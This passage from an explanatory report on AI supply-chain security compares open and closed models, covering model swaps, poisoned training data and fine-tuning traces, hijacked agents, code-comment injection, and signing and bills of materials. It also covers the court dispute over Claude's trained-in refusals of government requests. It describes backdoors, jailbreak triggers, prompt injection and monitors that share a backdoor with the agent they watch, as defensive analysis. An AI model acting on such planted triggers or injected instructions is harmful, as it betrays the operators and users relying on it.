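The last two rows are the same in every column, so changing the model's supplier doesn't protect against a poisoned document or skill. "Control" also doesn't mean "safe", because a company that trains its own model chooses the corpus but can't read billions of web pages. The company also takes over filtering, testing and storage security from the supplier, and a small company may do these jobs worse.

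### Open and closed models

The main security argument for open weights is that buyers can examine them. Buyers can scan the file, compare it with the original, replace the chat template, and repeat an investigation years later on exactly the same model. But anyone else can alter the file and upload it again, and nobody can recall the copies.

Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that, by some measures, modified versions of Chinese models on public repositories outnumber the contributions of the major US providers combined. Most are presumably harmless, but a buyer who uses one has to trust whoever modified it as well as the original developer.

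A closed model comes directly from one company, which is answerable for it and can repair it for every customer at once, but a bad version can spread just as widely. Banerjee, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, describes a "model swap", in which an attacker inside the supplier's systems replaces the weights with a poisoned version. No check on the training data would catch this, and customers would see no sign of the swap unless the model's behaviour changed noticeably.

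An accountable supplier can also miss poison in public data. Banerjee gives the example of Grok 4, a closed model trained on posts from X. So many of those posts contained one person's jailbreaks that a short tag associated with that person was enough to remove the model's restrictions. Banerjee knows of no evidence that anyone intended this.

Openly documented training data helps both auditors and attackers. Graf and colleagues could estimate how many poisoned comments reach a corpus because the makers of Dolma 3 published their filters. The researchers assumed that an attacker could run the same filters before posting. Feedback from the filters helped little with comments, but it might help more on a page the attacker owns, where the attacker writes all the text being scored.

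Open training data probably helps auditors more than attackers. Once someone discovers a trigger, anyone can search an open corpus for its source, whereas only the supplier can search a closed one. Banerjee also suggests running a finished model over its entire training set and watching for misbehaviour, which could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and the developer would need to be sure that nobody had changed the data since training. It would also miss poison like that of Bouaziz and colleagues, in which the trigger never appeared in the training data.

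### A hospital's choice

Suppose a hospital wants an agent that reads referral letters, consults the hospital's guidelines and books appointments. It could rent a closed model and let it retrieve the guidelines, or download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on 4,000 traces of clinic administration from a vendor.

The hospital rents its model, so it has to trust one supplier for everything in the weights. The hospital controls the guidelines itself, and can limit who edits them and log which ones the agent retrieves. The referral letters are riskier because anyone who can send one can put text in front of the agent. If a false guideline gets in, staff can delete it and check the bookings that relied on it.

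With the downloaded model, patient data can stay inside the hospital, and the model changes only when the hospital changes it. But the hospital now depends on the model's original developer, whoever uploaded the copy, and the trace vendor. If the vendor used a teacher model, the hospital also depends on the websites and tools the teacher used. In Boisvert and colleagues' shop experiment, about 100 poisoned traces were enough to plant a backdoor in a set of this size, and screening models missed most of them. The hospital would have to find the poisoned traces and fine-tune again to repair the damage.

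The fine-tuned agent has to read the same letters and guidelines as the rented agent, so it has all the same run-time exposure, plus the exposure from the traces.

For a hospital without staff who can test models, renting looks like the better choice if privacy rules allow the supplier to process patient data. If they don't, the hospital could download an open-weight model from its original developer, run it unchanged, and give it the guidelines through retrieval. This avoids relying on a trace vendor or an unknown uploader. Fine-tuning is worth the extra exposure only if the unchanged model can't do the work. In that case, traces recorded by the hospital's own staff would be safer than bought ones, though more expensive.

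A hospital that rents a model also needs a fallback, because the model may become unavailable. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to two newly released models after the US government placed export controls on them, as Masnick reported on the news site Techdirt. A hospital with a downloaded copy would have been technically able to keep using it.

### How much the supplier matters

Models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that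 an attacker had planted. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

These tests measure resistance to prompt injection and jailbreaks and provide no evidence of a backdoor. The figure of 12 is a ratio, so a buyer can't tell from it how often either kind of agent failed. The publisher wasn't neutral, since the announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates".

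CAISI may also have compared bare DeepSeek models with services that have additional protections. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the vendors' services, but that can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights aren't public. A buyer deciding whether to download a model or rent one faces much the same comparison, but that comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

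In May, CAISI (2026) followed up with an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind leading US models in capability. The evaluation covers capability and cost but not hijacking, so the 12-fold difference still describes models from 2025. It may be smaller or larger for newer models.

A supplier's training can also affect an agent's work unintentionally. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions subjects politically sensitive in China. The researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, sent each combination five times, and had another model grade the code. With a neutral prompt, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open model. When the prompt said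 the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%.

The gap that CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50% is 8 percentage points and rests on few responses. Each version of the prompt produced 50 × 5 = 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the neutral figure comes from another 250, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. Among 120 other versions of the prompt, one would expect three or four such gaps even if the wording had no effect. The overall pattern is more convincing, because mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure.

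DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. Because the weights were public, CrowdStrike could run the model without DeepSeek's filters and conclude that the refusals came from the weights. An outsider testing a closed model couldn't have told whether the weights or the filters were responsible.

CrowdStrike, which sells security products, thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training gave the model negative associations with certain groups, which affected unrelated work. For a buyer, the result still resembles a backdoor triggered by ordinary text, and testing the behaviour can't show whether someone planted it. CrowdStrike recommends testing an agent in the environment where it will work. Such tests should include the company's real name, location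 and customers, which standard benchmarks leave out.

*SecDrift* (2026) found that the choice of model affected code security more consistently than the industry named in the prompt did. Between 11.6% and 16.1% of each model's programs were vulnerable, excluding models that often declined to write code.

Choosing a different model may offer little protection once an attacker's text is in the prompt. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) planted insecure instructions in code comments and asked ten open-weight models to complete the code. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completions were vulnerable, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% for ordinary tasks. The two sets of tasks differed in other ways, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. Neither larger models nor models specialised in code were clearly safer.

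This doesn't contradict CAISI's result. Munir and colleagues tested only open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. An instruction to write insecure code also looks much more like normal work than an order to send a phishing email, so training against obvious attacks might not help against it.

### One base model in many products

Products from different vendors may share a base model, and a single backdoor in that model could affect all of them. Banerjee imagines a future in which a few coding agents write most new American software. An attacker who poisoned one of these agents would not have to break into each company that used it.

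A small calculation shows what sharing changes. Suppose that each base model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, and that there are 100 products. If they all use one base model, there is a 99% chance that none is affected and a 1% chance that all are. If each has its own, the average number affected is still one, but the chance that at least one is affected is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

On these assumptions, sharing a base model makes products fail together but doesn't increase the expected number compromised. Failing together is worse for a society that would have to replace them all at once. A constant 1% is also doubtful. A popular base model is a more valuable target, but more people examine it and its developer can afford better security.

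A backdoor in a widely used model doesn't necessarily affect many systems. Banerjee points out that testing before release would probably catch a trigger that fires in every American codebase, while an obscure trigger is easier to hide but affects only the few systems that contain it. Banerjee also suggests, more speculatively, that agents built on the same base model could pass a trigger to each other in ordinary messages, each activating the next.

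A coding agent and its monitor can share a backdoor even if the operator buys them from different companies, because both companies may have fine-tuned the same downloaded base model. The operator should therefore ask which base model each product uses.

Two base models that share no weights may still have trained on the same poisoned page, because their training data can come from the same source. Common Crawl supplies most of the documents in Dolma 3 and, according to Graf and colleagues, all of those in two other public collections, FineWeb and DCLM.

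### Signatures, pinned versions and bills of materials

Provenance tools help a buyer establish where a part came from and whether it has changed. Signing a model works as follows:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the release and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, which nobody else should have.
3. The buyer downloads the files, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.
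4. The buyer uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature on the manifest is genuine.

If both checks succeed, the files are exactly the ones that someone with the publisher's key signed. The checks would expose a copy altered by a stranger, including one with a Lazarus edit or a changed chat template, as long as the manifest covers every file the model needs. The buyer has to get the public key from a reliable source, because an attacker can sign a poisoned model with their own key.

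A signature can't show that a model was clean when the publisher signed it. A model poisoned through its pre-training data would pass the signature check, and so would one that an employee altered before release. A signature also doesn't make a model resist attacks. IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models, but Munir and colleagues found that family, among others, highly susceptible to planted comments.

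An operator can pin a downloaded model to the version they tested, just as a marketplace pins a plugin. Banerjee recommends checking the hash regularly while the model is in use, which would reveal a swapped model. Customers who rent a model can't check its hash because they never receive the file, though some suppliers let them request a dated version. Pinning also delays repairs, because a repaired version has a different hash and needs new tests.

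A bill of materials is a list of what went into a product. For an agent, it could name the base model, fine-tuning datasets, skills and software libraries, with a version and a hash for each. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for such lists, have fields for models and datasets. The supplier writes the list, and may leave something out or not know that a dataset was poisoned.

Complete lists of what each agent contains are mainly useful after researchers find a backdoor in a base model. A company that has them can look up which of its agents contain that model, instead of asking every vendor and waiting for replies.

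| Tool | What a successful check shows | What it can't rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed weights | Someone with the publisher's key signed exactly these files | Poison added before signing, or a stolen key |
| Pinned version | The file is the one the operator tested | Anything the tests missed |
| Bill of materials | What the supplier lists as ingredients | Omissions, errors, or poison in a listed ingredient |

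Banerjee goes further and proposes signed records of how a developer trained a model and on what data, with a checksum at each stage. These records would make it harder to add a dataset unnoticed, and would help investigators find the stage at which a model changed. But they couldn't show that the recorded data was harmless.

### Guidance and law

Official guidance recommends many of these tools. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) advises developers to check training data for signs of poisoning and tampering, and to keep provenance records for models and their components. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking for data, and hashes to defend against Carlini and colleagues' expired-domain attack.

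OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists supply-chain weaknesses and poisoning among the main risks in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025). Its separate list for agents, published in December 2025, adds poisoned memory and context. Following either list is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it, and neither gives a measured estimate of how much each precaution reduces the risk.

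Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components (model poisoning). The article doesn't prescribe signatures, pinning or any particular test.

The duty falls mainly on the system's provider. The hospital's booking agent would probably not be high-risk, but an agent that ranked emergency patients by urgency would be. A hospital that built such an agent for its own use would probably count as the provider, even if it rented the model. It would then have to address attacks on components it couldn't inspect, so it would need information and commitments from its supplier.

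The Act originally applied these duties to emergency triage from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for triage and August 2028 for regulated products. A hospital planning such a system has to check which date now applies.

### When the buyer distrusts the supplier

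Provenance tools protect a buyer from third parties, but they don't help if the buyer's concern is the publisher itself, as the US Department of War's was in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

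In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold one Pentagon designation of Anthropic. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Department was also unsure whether Claude would work as needed in an overseas operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about models "shutting down unexpectedly" and making military operations fail.

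Anthropic argued that Congress aimed the law at hostile states and other bad actors, not at an American company that openly enforces its contract. It also said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site that quotes the opinion at length. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the court a government that didn't trust the model could stop buying it.

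The judges disagreed mainly about intent. The majority focused on Anthropic's conduct rather than its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering only intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. CCIA, a technology trade association, supports her reading in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that the ruling could turn openly stated licence terms into a security risk.

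In August, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, had ruled the other way on the parallel designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She considered the Department's continued efforts to work with the company inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur who would poison its software", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The appeals court held that her ruling didn't control its own case, because the 2018 law defines the risk more broadly. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought that it probably would.

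The restrictions in this case were public, so they weren't a hidden backdoor. But the government's lawyers argued in the California case that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That argument applies to almost any supplier of a large model, including whichever one replaces Anthropic.

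The supplier couldn't later change a pinned copy on the Department's own computers, but the copy would still contain the restrictions from training. If the Department had access to the weights, it could try to train those restrictions out, though it would have to test whether that had worked. It would also need new versions eventually. The majority made this point in its answer to Anthropic, writing that the Department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Each new version would again contain whatever the supplier had trained into it.
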